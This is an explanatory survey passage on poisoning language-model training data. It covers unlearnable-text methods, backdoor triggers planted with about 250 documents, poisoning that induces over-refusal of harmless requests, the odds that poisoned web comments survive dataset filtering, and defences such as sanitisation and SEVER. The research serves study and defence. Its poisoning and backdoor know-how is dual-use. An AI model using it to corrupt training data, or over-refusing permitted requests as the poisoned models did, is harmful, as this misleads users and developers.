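The researchers fine-tuned six language models on three classification datasets. GPT-4o-mini classified 91.57% of film reviews correctly before fine-tuning, 97.79% after training on clean reviews and 87.47% after training on altered ones. An instruction-tuned Mistral-7B model had the largest drop on these reviews, from 94.70% before fine-tuning to 74.00% after training on altered ones. Llama-3.1-8B, without instruction tuning, still improved from 72.93% to 82.01% after training on altered reviews, but training on clean ones raised it to 96.72%.

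On a mixed set of tasks that asked for judgments such as positive or negative, clean data improved Llama-3.1-8B by 31.30 points, data with random words inserted by 20.25, and data with RegText's words by 12.51. Inserting random words was therefore enough to cause more than half of the improvement lost with RegText, and its choice of words accounted for the rest.

When Java and colleagues swapped words for synonyms and added spelling mistakes before training, they closed about two fifths of the gap in improvement between the altered data and clean data. The altered data then improved the same model by 18.52 points, compared with 29.44 for clean data treated the same way. Putting correct examples in the prompt after training did not repair the model. With eight examples, it scored 24 points lower than the original model did with the same examples.

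They also compared RegText with the 2023 method, but had the resources to apply the older method to only 3,200 of 96,000 news articles and 500 of 22,500 film reviews. Most models learned about as well from this data as from clean data, as the image experiments would predict when so little is altered. This result is weak evidence of how the older method would perform if an owner altered everything. GPT-4o-mini was a puzzling exception on the news articles, where its accuracy was 5.68 points lower after fine-tuning than before.

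### Rewritten questions

Misleading words work only if the data have labels to associate them with, and most instruction data have none. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a language model to rewrite questions so that other models would learn badly from them. The answers and multiple-choice options are left unchanged.

In each round, the rewriter, based on Llama-3-8B, produces four versions of a small batch of questions. A copy of Qwen3-8B takes one training step on each version, and the researchers measure its loss on a few clean questions it has not seen. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewriter more likely to produce the versions that caused the largest loss, with penalties if the text reads unnaturally or drifts from the original meaning. TextCloak returns to the classical two-level problem, but uses a rewriter instead of per-pixel gradients.

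The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | Rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
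| Average | 58.3% | 69.4% | 51.7% |

On average, training on the rewritten data left the model worse than before, but two tests, ARC-Challenge and MedQA, account for three quarters of the total loss. On MATH, the model still made most of the gain it would have made with clean data. The drop on HumanEval is only two or three problems out of 32. RegText and the 2023 method each lowered the same model's average score by less than two points, which suggests that methods designed for classifiers do not carry over to these tasks.

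The rewriter was trained against Qwen3-8B, so the table shows a favourable case for TextCloak. Results for eight other models varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 57.2% on ARC-Challenge after training on rewritten data and 86.2% after training on clean data, while Mistral-7B lost only 1.3 points on RACE. In a few cases, adding five random tokens to the end of each question did more damage than TextCloak. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.2% on ARC-Challenge after training with the random tokens and 59.7% after training on the rewritten questions.

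Some of these scores may reflect the form of the answers more than the model's knowledge. Before fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-20B got 21.6% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing among four options would give 25%. A model of its size can surely answer more school science questions than that, so its answers probably weren't in the form the test expected. Fine-tuning that disrupts the form of the answers could therefore look like a loss of knowledge.

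Zhao and colleagues tried adversarial training, paraphrasing the protected text, changing it to lower case and removing its punctuation. Adversarial training helped most, but none of these undid the protection. Human and AI raters judged the rewritten questions almost as natural and useful as the originals.

Most surprisingly, when only 20% of the training examples were rewritten and the rest were clean questions from the same dataset, accuracy still fell from 91.7% to 49.2% on ARC-Challenge and from 63.9% to 31.3% on MedQA. Mixing in clean questions from similar datasets had much the same effect. By contrast, error-minimising noise had done almost no harm when only 20% of the training images carried it.

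The shortcut explanation cannot easily account for this. If the rewritten questions merely offered an easy cue, the other 80% would still have taught the model the task, as the clean images did. Instead, the model ended far below its accuracy before fine-tuning, so the rewritten questions must have made it worse. The method rewards such damage, but that doesn't explain how questions with correct answers could cause so much of it. In the paper's only detailed example, the rewriter adds a short phrase about a step in solving the problem. A result so different from the image experiments needs replication, ideally with tests that distinguish wrong answers from answers in the wrong form.

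### Disclaimers that trigger safety behaviour

One method for text exploits a model's safety training. *Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) puts a short sentence before each training question and leaves the question and its answer unchanged. GPT-5.1 wrote these sentences in the style of legal warnings about safety, risk or liability. The data's owner needs no access to the model that someone else might train on it.

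They first observe that chat models process hazardous requests differently from ordinary ones. A small classifier given a model's internal activations could tell the two apart with over 90% accuracy. If a warning makes the model treat an ordinary question as hazardous, they argue, the model will process it along the pathways used for safety and learn little about the task. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four question-answering datasets and report that it learned much less, a result that also held for other models and fine-tuning methods.

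To find the cause, Zhang and Sun skipped one layer at a time and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the output probabilities changed. Certain layers made almost no difference in a normally fine-tuned model but mattered in the model trained with disclaimers, even when the question had no disclaimer. When they moved those layers into the normal model, it too failed on the questions it had trained on, while its answers to unrelated questions were largely unaffected.

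The transplant is good evidence that the damage lies in these layers, but weaker evidence that the damage has to do with safety. The researchers picked the layers because they differed between the two models, and any harmful change in training might produce such a difference. In the paper's worked example, the added sentence is an offer of dangerous information, not a legal warning, so the topic could matter more than the legal style.

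The training data contained no refusals. Every question came with a warning and led to a normal answer, which might be expected to teach a model to ignore warnings. Zhang and Sun describe the resulting outputs as "refusal-like or incorrect". In their opening illustration, the model is asked in which country a film was shot and, without refusing, gives the film's nationality and director instead. An obvious weakness of the method is that a trainer can recover the original text by deleting the added sentence.

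### Could a refusal be a shortcut?

The disclaimer study shows that safety training might interfere with learning, but it does not show that unlearnable data can make a model refuse. RegText and TextCloak also kept the correct answers, and their accuracy scores do not distinguish refusals from other failures.

A fixed refusal opening might still work as a shortcut. The cue in an unlearnable image is part of the input, whereas a refusal's opening is part of the output, but it can serve as a cue because the rest of a refusal tends to follow from its first few tokens. If the rest is always the same, the model can predict it without using the request. The loss on those tokens would soon be close to zero, and they would stop influencing training. The model would then have little left to learn except when to begin a refusal.

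None of these studies tested this hypothesis, and it doesn't explain what would prompt the opening. Violent words in the input might be one cue, since Kim and Kim found that models connect them with a stock refusal. The OPT experiment used randomly chosen instructions, which offered no such cue.

The comparison with unlearnable data is also limited because a network that starts from random parameters performs badly if it learns nothing, while a pretrained model can learn nothing from new data and remain as useful as before. A data owner would be satisfied if Qwen3-8B stayed at 78.7% on ARC-Challenge, but an availability attacker has to push it below that. To degrade a chat model that already answers harmless requests, the attacker would have to make it stop answering them. A model that has not yet been instruction-tuned is more vulnerable, since data that taught it nothing would leave it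 unhelpful.

An attacker who contributes 1% of an instruction dataset also controls far less of the data than an owner who alters all of it, and the image results suggest that noise of this kind would have almost no effect at that share. TextCloak's result at 20% is the main reason to doubt that this holds for text, but 20% is still twenty times the attacker's share.

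## How much poisoned data it takes

An attacker who supplies 250 documents controls 1% of a collection of 25,000, but only 0.001% of a collection of 25 million. To do the same harm in the larger collection, the attacker needs 250,000 documents if the damage depends on the poisoned share, but still only 250 if it depends on the number of poisoned documents.

Most poisoning research reports the amount of poison as a share of the training data. The refusal experiments varied the poison rate, and the reachability thresholds for classifiers are ratios of poisoned to clean examples. Because developers train larger language models on more text, an attack becomes harder as models grow if it needs a fixed share of the data, but not if it needs a fixed number of poisoned examples.

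### The same 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how much poisoned data an attack needs. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of them received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or double that ratio. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained every combination three times.

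The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a trigger. Souly and colleagues detected gibberish by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Random text has a much higher perplexity than sensible text. They compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

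With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so a more than 20-fold difference in share didn't change the result. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in each run, once the model had seen a certain number of poisoned documents.

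An experiment that used less compute continued the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, with poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. However, the model needed more of them when many shared a batch, the group of examples processed before each update to the model. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

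Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In each case, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. However, with 1,000 examples, the number needed fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers made each training update 16 times as large.

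They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests, and fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the total number of examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the size of the exponent by 14%, so success rises quickly with k. It depends far less on n. According to the formula, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only three or four. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is a guide only to the range they tested.

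The dataset's design may explain part of the result. For every harmful request with a trigger and a harmful answer, the dataset contained one without a trigger, followed by a refusal. All the extra data consisted of harmless instructions, so half of the harmful requests were poisoned however large the dataset became.

### Gibberish only on request

None of these attacks made a model worse for ordinary users. The models produced gibberish only after the trigger, and Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants the model to behave normally otherwise. The poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on all eight benchmarks. The attack denies service in a narrow sense, but it is a backdoor, so the 250-document figure does not estimate how much poisoned data an availability attack would need.

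One of the paper's side results is how often three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 100 harmless questions from XSTest. The original model refused 6%, a version fine-tuned without poison refused 29%, and a version fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, refused 39%. Most of the increase came from fine-tuning. The remaining difference is ten questions on a single poisoned model, so it could be chance. This also wasn't a test of poison that teaches refusal, because the poison taught the model to comply with requests.

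A backdoor planted in pretraining matters to users only if it survives the later stages that turn the model into an assistant. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which also introduced the gibberish attack. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on refusals.) They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied instruction tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one.

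The backdoor survived both stages. The finished chatbots produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and their output was otherwise indistinguishable from a clean model's. The denial-of-service attack persisted even at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens, which is the same order of magnitude as the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so the share and the number of poisoned tokens rose together, and their results don't show which of the two the attack depends on.

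Other backdoors were less durable. In the same study, a trigger for harmful answers did not survive. Souly and colleagues found that 100 corrective examples, in which the model answered German questions in English, cut the success of their language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with about 100,000 clean examples, success dropped almost to zero. The gibberish backdoor may have lasted because ordinary instruction tuning contains hardly anything that would teach a model not to write gibberish after a strange string, whereas the corrective examples dealt directly with the planted behaviour.

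### How general quality declines

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse a poisoned model becomes at predicting clean text, which is closer to availability poisoning. They poisoned the model with chats in which a trigger led to gibberish or to French. The test text contained no trigger, so any damage had spread beyond the planted behaviour.

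They trained five sizes of model, with 135 million, 388 million, 490 million, 774 million and 1.29 billion parameters, and compared each poisoned model with a clean one at the same point in training. The measure was the relative increase in perplexity:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 0.05. Across the poison rates they tried, the results roughly followed a power law:

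Δ ≈ C · r^a

Here r is the share of training tokens that are poisoned, and C and a are fitted constants. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as r falls. If r falls to a tenth of its value, the damage falls to a hundredth when a is 2, to a tenth when a is 1, and only to about a third when a is 0.5.

Early in training, the exponent was close to 1 in all the models. It then fell towards 0 in the smaller ones and rose above 1 in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both a and C increased with model size. The model sizes are not quite comparable, because the paper lists 39.9 billion training tokens for the largest model, twice what its formula for the training budget gives.

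### Why theory predicts a square

These exponents are surprising because a simple argument leads to a = 2. Suppose a model estimates a single number by averaging its training data, and the true average is 0. If a share r of the data is poison with the value 10, the estimate moves to 10r. The squared error on clean data rises by (10r)², or 100r², so doubling the poison rate quadruples the damage.

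Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for a large class of models. For a single parameter, their result is:

damage ≈ ½ · G · (g/h)² · r²

Let g be how strongly the poison pulls on the parameter at the clean solution, and h the curvature of the training loss there. The parameter then moves a distance of g/h per unit of poison. G is the curvature of the loss on clean test data. The damage grows with the square of the distance moved because the clean solution is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so a small step in any direction raises the loss very little.

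The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, that the clean model is exactly at a minimum, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Real training does not fully meet these conditions. Developers stop before the model reaches the minimum, while the loss is still sloped, so a small shift in the model changes the loss in proportion to the size of the shift. This accounts for an exponent of 1. Halder and colleagues also argue that a language model's loss is almost flat in a great many directions. Training makes progress in the steep directions first and reaches the flat ones late, so the length of training determines how many of the flat directions the model has learned.

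In their account, the part of the clean data still unlearned after training time T shrinks as T^(−β), while the influence of the poison grows as T^γ. The damage then has two main terms:

damage ≈ A · r · T^(γ−β) + B · r² · T^(2γ)

A and B are constants. The first term comes from poison combined with incomplete learning, and the second from poison alone. At the training time where the two terms are equal, the damage is proportional to r^(2β/(β+γ)). For example, with β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the exponent is 1.33.

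This explanation is plausible for the larger models, but there is a simpler one. At any fixed training time T, the formula adds a term in r to a term in r², and over a limited range of poison rates, such a sum can easily look like a single power between 1 and 2. The formula is harder to reconcile with the smaller models, because the researchers compared models at matched points in training, and a sum of positive terms in r and r² can never have an exponent below 1 when T is fixed. Their explanation for exponents near 0 relies on a training time that changes with the poison rate. They present their account as a possible mechanism that rests on several untested assumptions.

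An exactly solvable toy model in the same paper does produce exponents below 1. Each training example provides information about only one parameter, and a number q describes how often extreme values occur. If there is far more data than there are parameters, every parameter gets enough clean examples to dilute the poison, and the exponent is 2 − 2/q. If data are scarcer, some parameters get only a few clean examples, so a single poisoned example can control their values, and the exponent is q/(q + 2). For q = 2, the exponents are 1 and 0.5, so cutting the poison rate to a hundredth cuts the damage to a hundredth in the first case but only to a tenth in the second.

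The experiments do not prove that general decline depends on the share of poison. Each comparison used a fixed number of training tokens, so share and number again rose together. The poisoned model also saw slightly less clean text than its clean counterpart, which probably accounts for some of the damage. The reason to expect the share to matter is theoretical. If training minimises the average loss, and a share r of the data is poison, the objective is:

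(1 − r) · (loss on clean data) + r · (loss on poison)

With enough data, the total number of examples drops out, and only r is left.

### Preference data

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned the preference data used to train 22 models, which consists of pairs of responses with one marked as better. They aimed to make the models mention a chosen name or become worse in a chosen respect when a trigger was present. In the attack on helpfulness, with 5% of the data poisoned, the models' helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points with the trigger and changed by less than one point without it. Larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less vulnerable in others.

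For three of the models, they varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and counted how often the model mentioned the name. They report a log-linear relation. For Qwen-1.5-14B and the name "Trump", it was:

log f = 182.42 · r − 5.82

Here f is the frequency of the name. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies this frequency by about 6. The fit was close for most combinations of model and name, with R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) between 0.89 and 0.99. The lowest R² was 0.71.

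Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but by their equation, a poison rate of 0.1% raises the frequency of "Trump" only from about 0.30% to 0.36%. The equation also cannot hold at high poison rates. It gives 71% at 3% poison, not far from the measured increase of 83 percentage points, but an impossible 2,700% at 5%, so the true curve must level off somewhere in between. The dataset stayed the same size throughout, so this study also cannot show whether the effect depends on the share of poisoned examples or on their number.

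### Competition from clean data

The findings on triggers and on general decline are compatible if the poison's effect depends on how much clean text competes with it, as the experiments with the "James Bond" trigger suggested. If a trigger never occurs in clean text, every document that contains it is poisoned, whether the collection has 25,000 documents or 25 million. The model still needs enough examples to learn the behaviour, which would explain why 100 poisoned documents were too few and 250 were enough.

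Suppose the trigger is a phrase found in one clean document per million. A collection of 25 million clean documents contains 25 clean uses, so 250 poisoned documents make up 91% of the documents containing the phrase. In a collection of 25 billion, there are 25,000 clean uses and the poisoned share drops to 1%. If this explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should rise once clean uses become numerous. Souly and colleagues used strings that rarely occur in ordinary text, so their experiments could not show this.

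When poison is meant to make a model worse at everything, every clean document in the training data counteracts it, and this effect grows with the size of the dataset.

A study without any trigger allows a partial check. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to statements preferring the favoured company. They set the poison as a share of the tokens, but they also gave larger models more data, about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens can be calculated:

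| Parameters | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Models with similar numbers of poisoned tokens shifted by similar amounts, although the poisoned share of their training data differed by a factor of ten. Some results fit this pattern less well. A model with 150 million parameters and about 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted by 16.0 points, while one with 1.3 billion parameters and 520,000 poisoned tokens shifted by only 11.2. Still, the number of poisoned tokens seems to predict the effect better than their share does, even without a trigger. Ordinary web text rarely compares these companies directly, so a narrow topic, like a rare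 trigger, may leave little clean text to counteract the poison.

Apparently no experiment has tested whether over-refusal without a trigger depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the dataset. In the OPT experiment and the main attacks on chosen topics, the dataset stayed the same size, so a higher poison rate always meant more poisoned examples. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 used no clean data. If refusals compete with good answers to similar requests, as those experiments suggested, then whether a model refuses everything should depend mainly on the share of refusals in the whole dataset, and whether it refuses a single topic should depend mainly on the number of good answers about that topic. These are only predictions, and a model that already refuses some requests might need less poison than they suggest.

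### How much poison reaches the training data

An attacker who posts text on the web cannot control whether a developer collects or keeps it. Graf and colleagues estimated this chance for comments on public web pages. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with their own text, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the software used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

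Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Of the text inserted into pages as a test, 71.9% survived the step that extracts plain text. Only 5.5% of the extracted pages then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data.

An attacker would have to target every page in the crawl to get comments into 0.13% of its documents, which Graf and colleagues point out is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3. But getting 250 comments into the data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which they consider feasible with automation.

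The comparison with the 250 documents needs care because the inserted comments are much shorter. They averaged 37.5 words, or around 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. It isn't known whether 250 short comments would have a comparable effect. The estimate also assumes the attacker could post on every page with comments. In a separate count, only about 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account, and some sites may have protections that the saved pages don't show. Other developers' filters could also let through more or less than Dolma 3's.

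Supplying enough poisoned data is much harder when the goal is a general decline in the model. To make up 0.1% of a dataset of one trillion tokens, an attacker needs a billion tokens, or about 20 million comments of this length. If each attempt has a 0.13% chance of success, the attacker would have to try roughly 15 billion pages.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. The rewriting preserved 65.3% of the plain claims that one company was better than another, but only 1.2% of the gibberish poison. Gibberish has the strongest experimental results of any kind of poison, but it was among the least likely to survive rewriting. Graf and colleagues did not test refusals.

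Poison that reaches the training data can also lose much of its effect later in training. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained shifted by 19.0 points towards the favoured company after pretraining, but by only 2.6 points after instruction tuning. The smallest model kept more of the effect, with its shift falling from 18.6 points to 7.4. Since the gibberish trigger persisted, these results suggest that how much of the effect survives depends heavily on what the poison teaches the model.

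In January 2026, a campaign called Poison Fountain set out to get poisoned material into the data that AI companies collect. None of the studies above measured its effect, and outsiders would find it hard to measure because companies seldom disclose their training data and nobody outside has a clean copy of the same model for comparison. Getting a few hundred documents past the filters might be enough to plant a behaviour that clean text never contradicts. The campaign would probably have to poison a noticeable share of all the data the companies collect to make models worse in general.

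## Filtering, testing and repair

A developer worried about poisoning can remove suspicious examples before training, limit their influence during training, test the finished model and, if it refuses too much, repair it. Researchers developed the classical versions of these defences to protect small classifiers from availability attacks. Most tests of similar defences on language models have used backdoors, so there is little direct evidence of how well they work against poisoning that makes a model refuse too much.

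### Removing outliers

Sanitisation discards the data that looks most unusual. The reasoning is that harmful examples should look different from clean data, because poison that looked exactly like it would hardly change a model. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such automatic filters with linear support vector machines.

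The simplest filter averages the examples in each class and discards those furthest from the average. Suppose the filter represents each email as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every word the email contains. An ordinary email with 200 different words is √200, or about 14 units, from an empty email. An attack email with 90,000 different words, like those that ruined SpamBayes, is 300 units away, so the filter would easily catch it.

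A loss filter trains a model on all the data, including any poison, and discards the examples that the model fits worst. It should catch, for example, an obvious spam email labelled "legitimate". Of the other three filters, one measured an example's distance from its class average along the line between the two classes, another measured its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour, and the third measured how far it departed from the data's main patterns of variation.

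Earlier attacks, designed without considering defences, failed against these filters. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to get past all five. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Images were harder to poison. The error rate rose from 1% to about 8% for telling dogs from fish, and it hardly changed for the digits 1 and 7, whose classes are very well separated.

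The distance filter was still essential, because without it an attacker could change the model almost at will. The loss filter reduced the damage on Enron by a few percentage points, while the filters based on neighbours and patterns of variation gave almost no extra protection. These are worst-case results, because Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure.

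The loss filter can miss poison because the model used to measure the losses has already learned from it and may fit it well. Distance filters have a similar problem when they calculate the class averages from poisoned data. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) found that such filters can be much weaker than filters that use the true averages.

### Why a loss filter misses refusals

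Al Mamun and colleagues tried a loss filter on data poisoned to make a model refuse. They fine-tuned Llama-7B for six epochs on 10,000 examples, of which 1% were poisoned, and removed the half of the data with the highest loss. This removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as discarding half of the data at random would, so the poison rate stayed at about 1%.

The filter was based on an earlier proposal, which assumed that a model learns its proper task much faster than it learns the poison, so poisoned examples should have a high loss for longer. Al Mamun and colleagues argue that the filter failed because refusals are easier to learn than full answers. If refusals were much easier, though, the filter should have removed less of the poison than random deletion would. The result suggests that the poisoned examples and the other examples had similar losses by the time of filtering.

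This is a single test with one model and one poison rate. It also doesn't match the attack in the paper's main experiments, where the attacker trains the adapter and nobody else can filter the data. It still seems to be the closest published test of sanitisation against deliberate refusal poisoning.

### Fluency filters

For text, a natural way to look for outliers is to discard responses with high perplexity, which a language model finds improbable. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* reports average perplexities for the 5,200 responses that Shu and colleagues used in their refusal experiment, measured with the chat model Vicuna-7B. It also reports coherence, the score for how close a response is in meaning to its instruction:

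| Responses | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.90 | 0.62 |
| Fixed refusal sentence | 8.32 | 0.04 |
| Refusals written by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.68 | 0.59 |

At a poison rate of 1%, the fixed sentence appears 520 times, so a search for duplicates would find it. A fluency filter might also catch it, but a developer would hardly need one.

The model-written refusals were slightly more fluent than the clean responses, so lowering the perplexity limit would tend to remove good answers before refusals. GPT-4 had written the clean responses, and human answers might well have a higher perplexity. On a crowd-sourced dataset, such a filter could discard the volunteers' good answers and keep the refusals.

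A coherence filter has the same weakness. A refusal that explains why the model cannot answer a question about aeroplanes is still about aeroplanes, so it scores almost as well as an answer.

Rating the quality of responses separates good answers from model-written refusals better. On questions from the MT-Bench benchmark, GPT-4 gave good answers an average of 8.07 and refusals 4.36. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave higher averages, 8.93 and 6.71. But GPT-4's ratings had a standard deviation of about 3 points in each group, so any cut-off that removed most of the refusals would probably also remove many good answers. Shu and colleagues argue that the attack therefore remains hard to notice when a few refusals are mixed into a much larger set of clean responses. They left testing a filter to future work.

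### Asking a model to review the data

More recent studies have tested filters that use language models or other learned detectors. The results are mostly poor, but none of these studies used refusals as poison.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies poison that makes a model reveal private training data. The researchers ran three detectors of unusual text on the instructions, the responses and the two together. Five of these nine tests found no poisoned examples, and the best found 40% of them. A language model that judged each example on criteria including safety, privacy and whether the response addressed the request found 4%. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary, relevant training data with nothing harmful in them.

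*SafeTune* (2026) reports a similar failure with models that write code for chip design. Filtering the training examples by their meaning and structure reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks only from 94% to 91% in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and from 96% to 94% in CodeLlama-13B. The paper concludes that filtering alone is not enough.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) found that filters that stopped ordinary poison failed against covert poison, even when the defender knew how the attack worked.

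Refusals are much easier to filter out in one respect, because anyone can recognize one. A developer could search the training data for refusals much as Shu and colleagues counted them in their models' outputs. A judge that checks whether a response addresses the request should also flag a refusal of a harmless question, even though such a judge missed the privacy poison.

Deciding which refusals to keep is harder. Deleting legitimate refusals of harmful requests along with the poisoned ones would make the model less safe, so the reviewer has to judge whether each request deserved an answer. A model that over-refuses may do this badly if it is used as the reviewer.

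### Measuring the effect of each example

A developer can also judge a training example by how it changes the model, rather than by how it looks. Nelson and colleagues proposed this for spam filters in 2008 and called it Reject On Negative Impact. To check an email, they drew 20 other emails for training and 50 for validation. They trained the filter with and without the email and compared how many mistakes each version made on the validation emails. They averaged the difference over five such trials and rejected the email if it added too many mistakes.

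The method was tested on 120 ordinary spam emails and on seven versions of the attack that fills spam with dictionary words. On average, each attack email caused the filter to misclassify at least 6.8 more of the roughly 25 legitimate validation emails, while each ordinary spam email caused at most 4.4 more errors. A threshold between these two numbers caught every attack email without rejecting any ordinary spam.

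The method worked partly because the training sets were small. One email among 21 is nearly 5% of the data, whereas one among 10,000 is 0.01% and would usually have too little effect to measure. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and planned larger ones.

The method failed against the targeted attack, which blocks one particular future email. The damage appears only on emails like the target, and the validation set may contain none. Similarly, if poison teaches a language model to refuse questions about one political party, a refusal test without such questions will not detect the harm.

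It would also take an enormous amount of compute for language models. Checking all 52,000 examples in the OPT experiment with five trials each would take at least 260,000 fine-tuning runs, even if each run were small. Influence functions require less compute because they estimate the effect, using gradients to predict how a model would change if one training example were removed.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) tested standard influence functions on a related problem, finding the training text that makes a model produce toxic language. It removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained Pythia-160M, a small open model, from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%, so the paper proposes a different method. The result shows that estimating influence can be much less useful than measuring it directly, although toxic web text is not deliberate poison and refusals might be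 easier to trace.

### SEVER and robust training

Robust training is designed to limit the effect of any poison that remains in the training data. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that works with most ordinary training algorithms. It is based on the observation that poisoned examples can change a model substantially only if their gradients are large and point in roughly the same direction.

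SEVER first trains a model on all the data. It then computes the gradient of each example's loss and finds the direction v in which these gradients vary most. Each example i gets an outlier score:

τ_i = ((g_i − ḡ) · v)²

Here g_i is the example's gradient and ḡ is the average gradient. SEVER removes the examples with the highest scores, using a partly random cut-off, and retrains. It repeats this until the gradients no longer vary too much in any one direction.

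Suppose that 95 clean examples and 5 poisoned ones pull the model in opposite directions, and that the pulls cancel out at the end of training. If each clean example pulls with a strength of 1, each poisoned example must pull with a strength of 19. The scores are the squares of these strengths, 1 for each clean example and 361 for each poisoned one, so the poison stands out even though the trained model may fit it well.

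On the Enron emails with 1% poison, SEVER had an error rate of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for simpler filters and 3% for training on clean data. The test included attacks by Koh and colleagues that had got past those simpler filters. SEVER also helped in predicting how strongly drugs act on proteins. With 10% of the data corrupted, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data.

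Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that SEVER reaches parameters at which the gradient on clean data is small. Their bound on this gradient grows with the square root of the poisoned share but not with the number of parameters. For a convex loss, which has a single valley, a small gradient means that the model is close to the best possible one. The guarantee is much weaker for a neural network, because the gradient is also small for many poor models.

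Language models present two further obstacles. The proof requires the clean gradients to be well behaved, and the paper shows that this holds when the number of examples is at least roughly proportional to the number of parameters. But instruction tuning may use only 52,000 examples to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Storing a full gradient for every example would take about 730 terabytes at two bytes per number, although a developer could avoid this by using only part of each gradient or training a small adapter.

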